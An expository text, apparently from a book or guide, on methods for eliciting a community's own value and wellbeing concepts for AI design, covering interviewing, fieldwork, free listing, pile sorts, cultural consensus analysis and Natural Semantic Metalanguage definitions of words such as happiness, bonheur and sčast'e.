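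In a descriptive question, the interviewer asks someone to describe something they know well, such as a day or a place. The answer is usually long, and the interviewer listens for the words the person uses. In a structural question, the interviewer picks one of those words and asks what it covers. In a contrast question, the interviewer asks how two or more things the person has mentioned differ, which brings out the distinctions the person makes.

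Suppose that an interviewer is talking to a woman in a farming village, who describes an evening at her sister's house with a word the interviewer doesn't know. The interviewer's questions might run like this:

1. "Can you take me through yesterday, from when you got up?" (descriptive)
2. "You had a word for the evening at your sister's. Can you tell me about another time like that?" (descriptive)
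3. "What else do people here use that word for?" (structural)
4. "Would you use it for a good harvest?" (structural)
5. "You have a different word for the harvest. What's the difference between them?" (contrast)
6. "Think of that evening, the harvest and your son's wedding. Which two are most alike, and how is the other one different?" (contrast)
7. "Would anyone in your family see this differently?" (descriptive)

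The interviewer now has a local word, some examples of its use, a case it doesn't cover and a hint of disagreement, without having mentioned wellbeing, happiness or values. The harvest question comes fairly late because it offers the woman an answer. The interviewer could get a fuller list by asking her to name everything that belongs under the word, a technique called free listing.

The *Four Cultures* interviews show how easily a question can suggest its answer. They opened with "What does good wellbeing look like to you?" and then asked what people did to maintain their wellbeing, "for example: physically, mentally, spiritually?" One Indian man said that a person should be fit physically, mentally, spiritually and financially. He may already have thought so, and he added "financially" himself, but the interviewer had supplied the other three terms. The researchers also asked everyone about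 their relationships, so their finding that social connection matters in all four countries is unsurprising.

One fix is to ask, "Can you tell me about a time in the last month when life was as it should be?" and then, "What do you do, if anything, to keep it that way?" Asking this still assumes that life can be as it should be. If people find that idea odd, the interviewer can go back to asking about yesterday.

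No wording completely removes the interviewer's influence, and Thin points out that a person's report of their happiness depends partly on the question and the setting. White and Jha cite the economist Angus Deaton, who found that changing the order of questions in an American poll affected reported wellbeing far more than the 2008 financial crisis did. Interviewers should therefore ask broad questions before specific ones and keep each answer with the question that prompted it. Life stories are biased too. The psychologist Gordon Allport observed that people writing about their lives dwell on conflict and pass over happy periods in silence, so someone who collects only dramatic stories will learn little about what makes an ordinary week good.

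People also shape their answers to please. In Zambia, White and Jha's team read out statements and asked whether, and how strongly, people agreed. For 36 of the 42 statements, the scores matched the wording, positive for positive statements and negative for negative ones. On family life, people tended to give the respectable answer. Open questions reduce the tendency to agree, but not the wish to look respectable. Interviewers can ask about a particular quarrel and how it ended instead of whether the family gets along, and they can come back once people know them better.

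An interview can also bring out things that people won't put into a score. White and Jha report that Laura Camfield and colleagues compared the scores people gave to areas of their lives with what they said in interviews. The two conflicted in more than half of the cases, though Camfield and colleagues don't state how many cases they compared, so the proportion is hard to interpret. One elderly man in Ethiopia gave a score that was low but positive, yet told the interviewer, "I am living a dead life, and I want to die." A model trained on that man's score would have learned something badly wrong about his wellbeing.

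### Participant observation and thick description

In participant observation, a researcher lives among the people she studies, joins in their daily activities and keeps notes. Schmer-Galunder says this usually lasts one to three years.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a wink to show why watching an action is not enough to understand it. One person's eyelid twitches, another person winks, and a third parodies the wink. A camera would record the same movement each time. A thin description reports only the movement, while a thick description adds what the person meant by it and the shared code that lets others understand it. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem in the noodle restaurant example, where several different reasons fit one booking.

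The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description central to his field, and his best-known example is the cockfight in Bali. Thinly described, it is a betting game in which two birds with metal spurs fight until one dies. Geertz adds that only men took part, many of them prominent in the village, and that the birds stood for their owners' masculinity. The fights were illegal, so attending one was also a small act of resistance to the government. Men staked large parts of their income at even odds, which is a poor way to earn money. Geertz thought they bet to show loyalty to allies and defend their standing. A system that inferred values from the bets alone might miss this and conclude that Balinese men enjoy risk.

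This reading is Geertz's own, though, and another observer might have given a different one. Thin complains that anthropologists seldom explain their methods. He quotes an encyclopedia entry's claim that few of them know any method beyond hanging around with people and trying to work out what is going on. Without an explanation of the methods, other people will find it hard to judge whether an interpretation is sound.

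Careful field notes are a partial answer. The researcher writes them the same day, with separate columns for what happened, what people said word for word, and her interpretation. A colleague can then accept her record of events and quotes but dispute her interpretation. She can also test some interpretations. For example, if men bet out of loyalty, they should avoid betting against a cousin's bird even when it looks weak, and she can watch whether they do.

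By observing people, researchers can notice some things that they would miss in interviews. People rarely mention what seems ordinary to them, and they don't always do what they say they do. At a village meeting, a researcher can see who speaks and who goes quiet when a certain man arrives. Schmer-Galunder calls fieldwork an impractical alternative for AI developers, and spending two years with every group that uses a chatbot is not feasible. A few weeks of observation alongside the interviews is more realistic. Interviews by chatbot cost less still, but they don't include this kind of observation.

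### Health among the Matsigenka

Carolina Izquierdo's research with the Matsigenka of the Peruvian Amazon shows how far an outsider's measure and an insider's judgement can differ. CELF's *Izquierdo, Carolina*, a profile from a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes her methods. She combined participant observation and in-depth interviews with free lists and pile sorts, in which people group items by similarity. For about two years, she followed illnesses as they unfolded, and she compared people's later memories of an illness with what she had seen. She also had health assessments that others had done earlier in the same community.

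Izquierdo (2005), in *When "health" is not enough*, reports that the Matsigenka's physical health had improved significantly over the previous 20 to 30 years by biomedical measures, but they thought their health and wellbeing had severely declined. To them, being healthy involved happiness, productivity and goodness as well as a healthy body. They blamed the decline on new sorcery and on pressures from outsiders, including missionaries, teachers, health workers, oil company employees and officials.

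Nostalgia might explain some of this, since people often remember their youth fondly. But better biomedical figures don't show that the Matsigenka were wrong about sorcery accusations or conflict over resources. They were answering a broader question than the doctors were. A designer who built a health assistant on the clinical measures would count the period as a success. A designer who only asked people to rate their health would notice the decline, but would probably look for physical causes.

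### Coding, and how many interviews are enough

After the interviews, researchers code the transcripts, labelling each passage by what it concerns. They begin with labels close to the speakers' own words, group similar ones into themes, and recheck earlier transcripts whenever they add a label. A second person should code some of the transcripts separately to show where the coders disagree. The team should keep the original passages attached to each theme, including any that fit badly. *Four Cultures* sorted its material by interview question into five topics and then looked for themes within each, which made it hard for a sixth topic to emerge.

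Critics often object that such samples are tiny. Researchers usually reply that they stop at saturation, the point where further interviews bring no new themes. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006), Greg Guest, Arwen Bunce and Laura Johnson tested when this happens, using 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes. Six interviews were enough to find 73% of them, and twelve to find 92%.

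Twelve interviews are not always enough. Ashley Hagaman and Amber Wutich (2017) analysed interviews from four countries and found that 16 or fewer were enough to identify the common themes at a fairly homogeneous site, but that identifying themes shared across all the sites took 20 to 40. Monique Hennink and colleagues (2017) found that nine interviews covered the range of topics in their study, but that understanding what people meant by them took 16 to 24. The higher range is more relevant to defining a value.

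Simple arithmetic shows what a small sample is likely to miss. If a share p of the group would mention a theme, and researchers pick n people at random, the chance that none of them mentions it is:

P(missed) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A theme that a fifth of people would raise has about a 7% chance of going unnoticed in twelve interviews. For a theme that only one person in twenty would raise, the chance is 54%, and it takes 59 interviews to bring it below 5%. A team can therefore learn what is widely shared from a dozen interviews but will often miss what matters to a minority, so if it cares about a minority, it has to seek out its members.

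Saturation also depends on whom the researchers ask and what they ask. Twenty interviews with village leaders may stop producing new themes because the leaders think alike. By these standards, the seven Russians in the *Four Cultures* study, who spoke for about 20 minutes each, are too few. *Nuya kankantawa (we are feeling healthy)* (Bussalleu, King and Pizango, 2021) has a stronger basis, with 40 semi-structured interviews and further informal ones about what it means to be healthy in two Shawi communities in Peru.

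### Taking the results back

Before anyone builds on the themes, the researchers take them back to the people they interviewed. They read out a short account of what they think a word or value means, with an example, and ask "What is wrong with this?" rather than "Is this right?", because people who want to be polite will agree with the second. It helps to include one deliberately doubtful example and see whether anybody objects. The researchers should hold some of these conversations privately, because in a group a leader may correct the account in front of people who preferred the original.

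Communities can also take part in the research from the start. Bussalleu and colleagues used a participatory design with the Shawi, and *Good life is to be in peace and harmony* (2024) reports a collaborative study with the Kankuamo of Colombia, based on three focus groups. Participants in a group can immediately correct one another and the researcher. Quieter participants may go along with the rest, so focus groups work best alongside individual interviews.

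### From interviews to a local measure

Two research programmes went further and turned open interviews into questionnaires. The Wellbeing in Developing Countries group, based at the University of Bath from 2002 to 2007, worked in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Peru and Thailand. It gathered information on people's livelihoods and what they wanted from life, and concluded that wellbeing has material, relational and subjective sides. In Bangladesh, for instance, it found that poor people depend heavily on social and political connections for access to resources.

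To build its measure, the group asked people in the communities what they needed to be happy or to live well, and turned the answers into a list of goals. In Thailand, Woodcock, Camfield and colleagues, in *Validation of the WeDQoL-goals-Thailand measure*, had interviewers go through 51 goals with 369 people. Each person rated how necessary a goal was, from 0 to 2, and how satisfied they were with it, from 0 to 3. The two ratings were then multiplied:

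weighted attainment = necessity × satisfaction

A woman who thinks well-behaved children are very necessary (2) and is slightly satisfied with hers (1) scores 2 out of a possible 6. Because the score comes from multiplying the two ratings, a vital goal she has completely failed to reach scores 0, and so does a goal she doesn't care about. Anyone calculating an overall score therefore has to exclude the goals she considers unnecessary.

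*Inner Wellbeing* (White, Gaines and Jha, 2013) reports that the final Thai list had 44 goals, about a third of them specific to Thailand. Some, such as having loving-kindness for others, would be unlikely to appear on a Western list. Woodcock and colleagues found that unweighted satisfaction scores gave a broadly similar picture with less calculation. The necessity ratings are still useful to a designer, because they show what people care about as well as how things are going.

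The same programme tested an index in which people name the areas of life that matter to them and then rate each area. Camfield and Ruta (2007) compared its scores with semi-structured interviews in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Thailand. People whose interviews indicated better health and material circumstances also scored higher on the index. Camfield and Ruta recommend extensive training for interviewers, which adds to the cost of the method.

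White and colleagues object that the Thai list treats people as consumers, who want things and are satisfied or dissatisfied with what they get. This view suits a goal such as a house better than one such as loving-kindness. They also doubt that such different goals belong on one scale. They developed their own measure, of what people feel able to do and be, in rural Zambia and in villages in Chhattisgarh, central India, where more than half of the respondents had no schooling.

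They took most of their topics from a Sri Lankan programme that had asked people what it meant to live well, and added others from their own research. During ten weeks of piloting across the two countries, they asked people what each question made them think of. Villagers in India kept bringing up money. One man, asked about harmony at home, replied that he and his father had both been ill and there were money worries, so how could there be happiness? The researchers had thought *sukh shanti*, "happiness and peace", was the closest local term to wellbeing, and now realised it also implied having enough to live on. They added a set of questions on economic confidence, including one about being able to look after guests properly.

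Piloting also changed the form of the questions. Villagers found statements confusing because they didn't realise that the "I" in a sentence the interviewer read out meant them. The team switched from statements to questions, and from a numerical scale to graded answers in words. An abstract question about satisfaction with the place of religion in one's life became "How well are your gods and goddesses looking after you?"

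The team needed several attempts to get a measure that worked statistically. They used factor analysis, which checks whether answers to questions on the same topic vary together. The data from Zambia in 2010 were too uneven to analyse. In India in 2011, with 287 people, a version with eight connected topics failed. A revised version with seven topics and 35 questions succeeded there in 2013, with 335 people. Gaines and White, in *Developing nations and developing surveys*, report the same seven topics in Zambia, with 344 people in 2012. The seven-topic model fitted the Indian data significantly better than a model with a single overall factor, although the simpler model was also adequate. Two of the seven topics, participation and social connections, were almost indistinguishable. Villagers in two countries corrected a framework that came from Sri Lanka and from academics, so the result reflects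 their views considerably more than a translation would, but less than a list of their own categories would.

After 2011, the team dropped one topic, the local environment. One reason was that everybody there shares the same surroundings, so answers varied little from person to person, and factor analysis needs variation. For example, when asked how badly people would suffer if the forest declined, nearly everyone gave the most serious answer. Such a question is almost useless for telling individuals apart, but the answer may be the most important one in the survey for someone trying to find out what a community values. A designer who adopts a local measure should therefore also request the questions that its developers removed.

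## Finding local categories and testing whether they are shared

After the interviews, a designer has dozens of local words but little idea which ones most people would use. One woman's word for the evening at her sister's might be common across the district or known only in her family. Anthropologists have some quick techniques for finding out which words are common, and a statistical test of whether a group shares one set of answers.

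### Free listing

In free listing, an interviewer asks people, one at a time, to name everything they can think of under a heading such as "things that make a life good here". The heading should use a local word from the earlier interviews. Familiar items tend to appear on more lists and nearer the top, and the salience score combines the two. On each person's list, an item scores

(L − R + 1) / L

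where L is the number of items on the list and R is the item's position. It scores 0 if the person doesn't mention it. The salience score is the mean over all respondents. Suppose that "having guests" comes first in a list of four, third in a list of five, and nowhere in a third person's list. Its salience is (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.53.

Aguilera-Velasco, Acosta-Fernández and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural Consensus About Happiness Among the Elderly*, asked 36 older people in Guadalajara, Mexico, for the first five words that "happiness" brought to mind. Half of the women named children and 44% named tranquility, while 56% of the men named health and 39% named children.

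They ranked the words by a different formula, multiplying each word's frequency rank by its average position. This put "laughter", which one woman out of 18 had named first, above "family", which five women had named. The salience score reverses the order, giving "family" about 0.18 and "laughter" about 0.06 if every list had five words. It is therefore worth checking which formula produced a ranking before using it.

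A high salience score means that an item comes to mind easily, not necessarily that it matters. People may leave out something important, such as clean water, because they take it for granted. Researchers also have to decide which words count as the same item. The Guadalajara team merged "content" and "happy" for the women but kept them apart for the men, which makes the two lists harder to compare.

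The heading people are given in a free-listing task matters too. *The folk conception of the good life*, a dissertation that begins with such a task, cites evidence that people's ordinary idea of a good life may include morality and aesthetic values as well as wellbeing. A designer who asks only about happiness could miss the moral and aesthetic values, so it makes sense to try two or three headings.

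### Pile sorting

A pile sort shows how people group the items from a free list, which the list alone doesn't show. The researcher writes each item on a card and asks people to put the cards that belong together into piles. They can make as many piles as they like, and they explain what the cards in each pile have in common. If people can't read, the researcher can use pictures or objects instead of words.

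The researcher then calculates the share of people who put each pair of cards in the same pile. If 15 out of 20 people put "work" with "children", the pair's similarity is 0.75. A clustering program joins the most similar cards first and draws the result as a tree. People's explanations of their piles are at least as useful as the tree, because they show whether people work for their children's sake or expect their children to work.

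Another 40 people sorted cards for the Guadalajara study. The trees for men and women both had two main branches, which Aguilera-Velasco and colleagues called economic stability and support. On the women's tree, having a job was close to paying debts and getting government help with medicine.

The setting probably influenced this, because the researchers had approached people near a hospital for patients without social security and at an office where older people apply for government aid. They had also added a card about paying debts, because many women had mentioned debts when explaining their lists. The trees also simplify how people sorted the cards. When the researchers plotted the cards on a map meant to place similar cards close together, the fit was poor for both sexes.

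### Cultural consensus analysis

Cultural consensus analysis tests whether people share one set of answers and estimates what those answers are. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed it for researchers who know neither the right answers nor which respondents are well informed. It infers both from how much respondents agree, since people who know the answers will give the same ones, while people who are guessing will agree only by chance.

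For yes/no questions such as "Can someone live well here without owning land?", a respondent's competence, D, is the probability that they know their group's answer. If they don't know it, they guess yes or no with equal probability.

Two respondents, i and j, both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer half the time. The proportion of questions on which they agree, M, should therefore be

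M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2

which rearranges to

2M − 1 = DᵢDⱼ

The left-hand side is their agreement corrected for guessing. It equals the product of their competences, so three people are enough to work out all three competences:

| Pair | Agreement M | Corrected agreement 2M − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| A and C | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| B and C | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Multiplying the first two corrected values and dividing by the third gives A's competence squared: 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. A's competence is therefore 0.9, B's is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8, and C's is 0.54/0.9 = 0.6. With more people, there are more pairs than unknowns and the equations won't all hold exactly, so a computer finds the competences that fit best.

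The next step is to estimate the answers by giving more weight to people with higher competence. Each person's vote gets a weight of

ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)]

Each person's weight is the logarithm of the odds that they answer correctly. The weights are 2.94 for A, 2.20 for B and 1.39 for C. If A says yes and the others say no, "no" wins by 3.58 to 2.94, but the probability that "no" is correct is only about 65%. If B and C each had a competence of 0.5, their combined weight would be 2.20 and "yes" would win.

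Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false trivia questions. The competences they estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The weighted votes gave the right answer to every question but one, where most of the students wrongly believed that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus. Unlike trivia, a question about what makes life good has no answer key outside the group, so the method can only recover the prevailing view.

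### Testing for a single shared culture

The calculation will produce competence scores for almost any group, including one with no shared answers. Researchers therefore use factor analysis to test whether the answers are shared. It breaks the table of corrected agreements into separate patterns, or factors, each with an eigenvalue, a number that measures how much of the agreement the factor accounts for. If everyone shares the same set of answers, the first factor should be much larger than the rest, and everyone should have a positive score on it. The usual rule requires the first eigenvalue to be at least three times the second.

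Weller found that people in a Guatemalan town largely agreed about which diseases were contagious but not about which needed "hot" or "cold" medicine, a distinction that many writers had assumed people in Latin America shared. She asked them to sort 27 diseases, first by contagion and then by the type of medicine needed. For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, with an average competence of 0.82. For hot and cold, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores on the first. The other 12 didn't share a single set of answers either. An interviewer who had talked to one confident healer might have recorded a hot–cold system as the local view.

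When people do share answers, samples can be small. If average competence is 0.7, nine people are enough to settle at least 95% of yes/no questions with 99% confidence. At 0.5, it takes 17 people to reach even 95% confidence. These figures are valid only if the method's assumptions hold.

### What the method assumes

Romney and colleagues assume that one set of answers applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that a person's competence is the same for every question. Their simulations suggest that differences in difficulty between questions do little harm. Independence matters more, so answers from a group discussion cannot be used, because people can copy one another.

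The basic version also assumes that people who don't know an answer are equally likely to say yes or no. This is a serious problem for value questions, since people often agree with an interviewer, as the Zambian villagers did. Suppose two people know nothing and each says yes to a random 90% of the questions. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which gives a corrected agreement of 0.64 and an apparent competence of 0.8 each. A village of such people would pass the eigenvalue test. Romney and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with covariance, which measures whether people say yes to the same questions and isn't inflated by a general habit of saying yes.

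They also designed the model for shared beliefs, not personal tastes, so "What do people here think a good son does?" suits it better than "What do you want from your son?" But a daughter-in-law may know exactly what people expect of her and hate it. The analysis would give her a high competence score, and a system trained on the answers would learn to recommend that she meet those expectations.

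Subgroups break the method, and small ones can go unnoticed. If two camps disagree on most questions, the second eigenvalue will be large or some people will have negative scores. But if 15 people give identical answers to every question, and five others agree with one another on every question but with the 15 on only 80% of them, the corrected agreement between the two groups is 0.6. Everyone has a positive score and the first eigenvalue is about six times the second, so the data pass the test easily. The method then takes the majority's answer on every disputed question. If the five were the only women in the sample, researchers would report the men's views as the culture of the village.

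*Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers an alternative to the eigenvalue ratio for judging how well the model fits. But no single measure of fit will show what a minority thinks, so it is safer to analyse the likely subgroups separately and compare their answers question by question, even when the whole sample fits the model.

Designers should also be cautious about dismissing people with low competence scores. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* warns that estimated competences can vary even when people don't differ in what they know. On questions about values, someone with a low score may also understand the majority's view but reject it.

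### The good life in Croatia and Guadalajara

Peternel, Malnar and Martinović Klarić (2017), in *Content and Distribution of Cultural Knowledge about Leisure Time, Social Participation*, used both free listing and consensus analysis to study ideas of the good life among Croatian students in their last year of secondary school. They first interviewed students in four cities until nobody added anything new. The answers from these 20 students produced 124 items in seven groups. Then 469 students rated from 1 to 5 how important the items were for young people in Croatia to have a good life.

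For material goods, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second was 5.09, above the threshold of 3. The students gave high ratings to avoiding debt and to having savings, a home and a safe car, but low ratings to being rich and to owning jewellery or expensive clothes. A designer who took teenagers' talk about money as a desire for luxury would have misunderstood these students.

For leisure and social participation, the ratio was only 2.34, so the students as a whole had no shared model. Women and men each had one when analyzed separately, with ratios of 4.33 and 3.01, but their answers differed. Women gave high ratings to reading, environmental action and joining political parties, which men rated low. Men rated only sport and following the news highly, so averaging the two groups' ratings would have produced a list that suited neither.

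Results differed by location as well as by sex. Students in Zagreb passed the consensus test with a ratio of 3.50, but those in Split, Knin and Vukovar all failed, with ratios below 2. Agreement also varied by topic. Peternel's *The analysis of cultural consensus model of two good life sub-domains* examined health and migration, and surveyed 474 parents and 158 teachers as well as students. The students shared a model of health but not of migration.

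These results call for some caution. Because the students gave ratings, the researchers used a version of the method in which competence is how closely a person's ratings follow the group's, rather than the share of answers they know. The question was also about young people in general, so a student could answer it without revealing what she wanted for herself.

The published eigenvalues are also puzzling. With 469 respondents and the competences reported for material goods, the first eigenvalue should be about 230, but the article gives 6.7. The ratios may still be correct if the software rescaled both numbers. But if the analysis compared items instead of people, the ratios don't test for shared culture.

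The Guadalajara pile sorts suggest that people shared the categories, but their agreement was close to the level below which the method becomes doubtful. The ratio was 5.92 for men and 6.16 for women, and average competence was 0.53 and 0.55 respectively. Romney and colleagues warn that their assumptions probably fail when the average correlation between two respondents is much below 0.3. Squaring average competence gives a rough estimate of that correlation, 0.28 for men and 0.30 for women. The agreement was also fairly limited in scope, since a pile sort shows which words people group together but not how much each one matters.

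### Finding value words in text

All these techniques require access to the people concerned. Candidate words can be easier to collect from dictionaries and other texts, which sometimes include ideas that nobody mentioned in an interview.

Boele De Raad and colleagues looked for values in dictionaries, on the assumption that people have words for what matters to them. In these studies, judges go through a dictionary and pick out every word that could name a guiding principle in life, then remove obscure words and near-duplicates. A large sample of people rate how important each remaining word is to them, and factor analysis groups the words that people rate alike. De Raad and Jan Pieter van Oudenhoven did this for Dutch, and De Raad and other colleagues later compared value words in the Netherlands, Austria and Spain.

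This method starts from a language's own vocabulary instead of a list like Schwartz's, which is an advantage. But it works best for values that have a one-word name. A value that people express in a proverb, or only by how they treat guests, won't have a dictionary entry. Many languages also don't have a large dictionary, and the judges choose which words reach the raters based on their own idea of what counts as a value.

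The psychologist Tim Lomas searched across languages instead. In 2016 he published a collection of 216 "untranslatable" words related to wellbeing, such as the Danish *hygge*, and sorted them into feelings, relationships and character. He found them largely through websites and personal contacts, and has since expanded the collection. It is useful for thinking of questions to ask, but weak evidence about what anyone values, because words were included for being hard to translate into English, and speakers of the language may rarely use them. The collection was meant to capture ideas that English lacks words for, but its short English definitions can lose what is distinctive about them.

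Axies, a method named after the Greek word for values, starts from people's opinions. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, designed it to find the values that matter in a particular context, since a list meant for all of life may be too general to guide a decision about, say, wind farms. It combines human annotators with software in two stages:

1. Exploration. Each annotator reads opinions one at a time and writes down the values behind them, with a few keywords for each. The software represents every opinion as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and always picks the one least like those the team has read and the values the annotator has already noted. Annotators stop when new opinions no longer add anything.
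2. Consolidation. The annotators pool their lists, and the software shows them the two most similar values. They merge the pair, reword it or leave it alone, then go on to the next. At the end they write a sentence for each value on what someone who holds it is trying to achieve.

In the test, two teams of three worked through Dutch citizens' opinions on lifting COVID-19 restrictions (59,461 opinions) and on local energy policy (3,221). Exploration took each person a little over an hour per topic, and consolidation took each team about two more hours. The energy lists included "landscape preservation" and "energy independence", neither of which is among Schwartz's ten broad values. Two evaluators rated how much each value would help a policymaker, and they rated the values listed for a topic significantly more useful for that topic than Schwartz's. Liscio and colleagues also report that the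 lists don't depend on who applies the method.

That last claim seems a bit strong given that it rests on only two teams. Both teams found autonomy and safety in the COVID-19 opinions, but only one listed "nuclear family" and only the other listed "acceptance of misbehavior". All six annotators were researchers working on values, and the two evaluators were graduate students with a background in policy.

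A bigger problem for work across cultures is that the annotators read machine translations of the opinions from Dutch into English, not the citizens' own words. No citizen checked the lists either. Axies avoids imposing a fixed set of values, but its categories still come from the annotators.

Since 2025, some researchers have used language models to read the text. *Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, used a model to identify 3,307 values that the company's assistant, Claude, had expressed in more than 300,000 conversations. The same year, Ye and colleagues adapted the dictionary method in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, using language models to collect and organise the value words. Both projects study the values of AI systems, not those of a community. They show that a model can read far more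 text than six annotators could, but they don't show that its names for values would mean anything to the people who wrote the text.

A researcher can easily test words taken from a text, whether an annotator or a model picked them, by writing them on cards, mixing them with words from free lists and including them all in a pile sort. If participants can't say what a card means, or set it aside as something nobody there would say, the word is probably the annotator's or the model's rather than theirs.

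## Defining a value word without borrowing English concepts

By this stage a designer has a few local words that people recognise, and some idea of which ones the community shares. Before training or testing a system on one of them, she has to write down what it means. A bilingual dictionary only gives her the nearest English word, which has its own assumptions.

People can easily substitute an English word without noticing. In September 2009, English-language newspapers reported that the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, wanted a "happiness index". Wierzbicka writes in *What's wrong with «Happiness Studies»?* that she doubted this because the usual translation of "happiness" is *bonheur*, and many French speakers find the idea of measuring *bonheur* rather bizarre. When she checked the French papers, most said that he wanted to measure *bien-être*. The English-language journalists had written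 "happiness" even though English has a close equivalent of *bien-être*, "well-being".

### Primes, explications and cultural scripts

Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM) is a method for defining words without this kind of substitution. Wierzbicka proposed it in 1972 and later developed it with Cliff Goddard and others. A metalanguage is a language for describing other languages. Hers consists of semantic primes, a few dozen meanings that she thinks every language can express and nobody can define in simpler terms. They include SOMEONE, PEOPLE, GOOD, BAD, KNOW, THINK, WANT, FEEL, HAPPEN and BECAUSE.

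An explication uses these primes to paraphrase a harder word. If the primes exist in every language, an analyst can translate an explication into another language without changing its meaning. She couldn't do this with a definition that contained "contentment", because she would first have to find out what the word means and whether the other language has a word for it.

A prime is one sense of a word, and the word may have others. Goddard and Ye (2014), in *Exploring “happiness” and “pain” across languages and cultures*, note that in many languages the word for FEEL also means "taste" or "smell", and the word for THINK can also mean "worry" or "count". Some languages express a prime with a phrase or with part of a word.

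Primes also have a shared grammar, which limits how analysts can combine them. People in any language should be able to say that someone thinks about something, thinks something good or bad about it, or "thinks like this", followed by the thought itself. Many languages don't express opinions with a construction like the English "I think that she's at home", so explications usually present thoughts as if quoting them.

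Goddard and Ye's explication of "He was happy" has four parts:

1. For some time, he thought in a certain way.
2. He thought that many good things were happening to him as he wanted, that he could do many things as he wanted, and that this was good.
3. Because of this, he felt something good.
4. The feeling was like what people often feel when they think this way for a while.

They limit this explication to sentences of this form, because "happy" means something slightly different in "I'm happy with my job".

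Some words would need extremely long explications if analysts used only primes. Analysts therefore also use semantic molecules, such as "children", "water" and "mouth", which they define in primes once and then reuse. Not every molecule exists in every language, so an analyst has to check that the language being studied has each one before using it.

NSM authors use the same vocabulary to write cultural scripts, which describe widespread attitudes in a society rather than define a particular word. Most scripts start with "many people think like this". A script for the modesty norm that can distort survey scores might be "many people think like this: it is bad if someone says to other people: 'I live very well'". Keeping scripts separate from definitions is important because if a designer wrote this norm into the definition of a local word for living well, a model might learn that people who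 boast aren't living well.

Published figures on how many languages NSM covers measure different things. Goddard and Ye say that linguists have drawn up tables of equivalents for the 65 primes in about 30 languages. The volume they introduce contains about 50 explications of words related to happiness and pain in eight languages. Wierzbicka mentions hundreds of studies, but several can concern the same language. The 30 languages with tables are less than 0.5% of the world's roughly 7,000, but Wierzbicka claims that the primes exist in all languages, while Goddard and Ye say "all or most".

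### From examples to a definition

Goddard and Ye admit that no mechanical procedure exists for writing an explication, but they give three conditions a good one should satisfy. It has to make sense to native speakers in place of the word and have the right implications. It can contain only primes and molecules, in combinations that the shared grammar allows. It also has to be coherent as a whole.

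Suppose an analyst wants to define the word that the woman in the farming village used for an evening at her sister's house but wouldn't use for a good harvest. The analyst can work through seven steps.

1. Collect uses. The analyst gathers a few dozen sentences from interviews, everyday talk and any written texts. She also records sentences that speakers reject, the word's opposites, and the words that often appear beside it.
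2. Draft. She separates the word's senses, then writes an explication for one of them. Her first attempt might be: "someone is with some other people for some time; this someone thinks like this: 'these people want to do good things for me, I don't want to be in another place now'; because of this, this someone feels something good".
3. Substitute. She puts the draft in place of the word in each sentence. If the woman also uses the word for her son's wedding, when she had been on her feet since dawn and longed to go home, the thought about not wanting to be elsewhere can't be part of the meaning.
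4. Check what follows. The draft implies that other people are present, so she asks whether a man alone in his field could feel this way. If he could, company is common on such occasions but isn't part of the meaning.
5. Cut. She removes one line at a time. If the shorter version still fits every sentence that speakers accept and excludes those they reject, she leaves the line out.
6. Translate. She and a local speaker put the draft into the local language. If a line sounds strange there, it may contain a hidden English idea, or the translator may have chosen the wrong sense of a word.
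7. Ask speakers. She tells people who didn't help with the draft some short stories, each of which contradicts one line, and asks whether the word still fits.

Stories are easier to judge than explications. Goddard and Ye acknowledge that explications are much longer than dictionary definitions and can be difficult to take in as a whole. A farmer who politely approves a ten-line explication may not have followed it, but he can easily say whether the word fits a story about a lonely man at harvest time.

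### Happiness, *bonheur*, *Glück* and *sčast'e*

Wierzbicka defines two senses for each of the words "happiness", French *bonheur* and Russian *sčast'e*. One is roughly a state that someone can have, as in "the pursuit of happiness", and the other is a feeling at a particular time.

She describes the English state as one in which someone can feel something good for some time because they can think that some good things are happening to them as they want, that they can do many things as they want, and that this is good. They can feel as people do when they have such thoughts. She adds in the final line that it is good for the person if things are like this.

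The French state, by contrast, begins when something very good happens to someone, such as having children. Because of this, the person can think for some time that something very good is happening to them, that this is very good, and that such things don't often happen to people. They can then feel something very good, and it is very good for them if things are like this.

The explication of *sčast'e* has the same lines as that of *bonheur*, except for two changes. It includes the rarity of the event as a fact, as well as a thought in the person's mind. Its ending states only that it is very good if someone can think and feel like this, and leaves out what is good for the person. Wierzbicka made the second change because *sčast'e* seems slightly less personal than *bonheur*. For example, the poet Boris Pasternak called it *sčast'e* that poetry cannot fake maturity, without saying whose *sčast'e*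 it was.

The words also differ when people use them for a feeling:

| | "A moment of happiness" | "What *bonheur* to see you again!" | "I experienced real *sčast'e*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actual event | Not required | Not required | Something happens, and the person thinks about it |
| The feeling | Good | Very good | Very good, and of a kind people seldom have |
| The typical thought | Something good is happening to me as I want | Something very good is happening to me | Something very good is happening |
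| Control | I can do something as I want | None | None |
| Rarity | None | This seldom happens to people | This seldom happens |
| Surprise | None | None | I hadn't expected it to happen to me |
| Wanting more | None | None | I can't want anything else now |
| A closing judgement | None | None | It is very good to be able to think and feel this |

In these explications, the thoughts identify a feeling by comparison, so a person can have the feeling without thinking every line.

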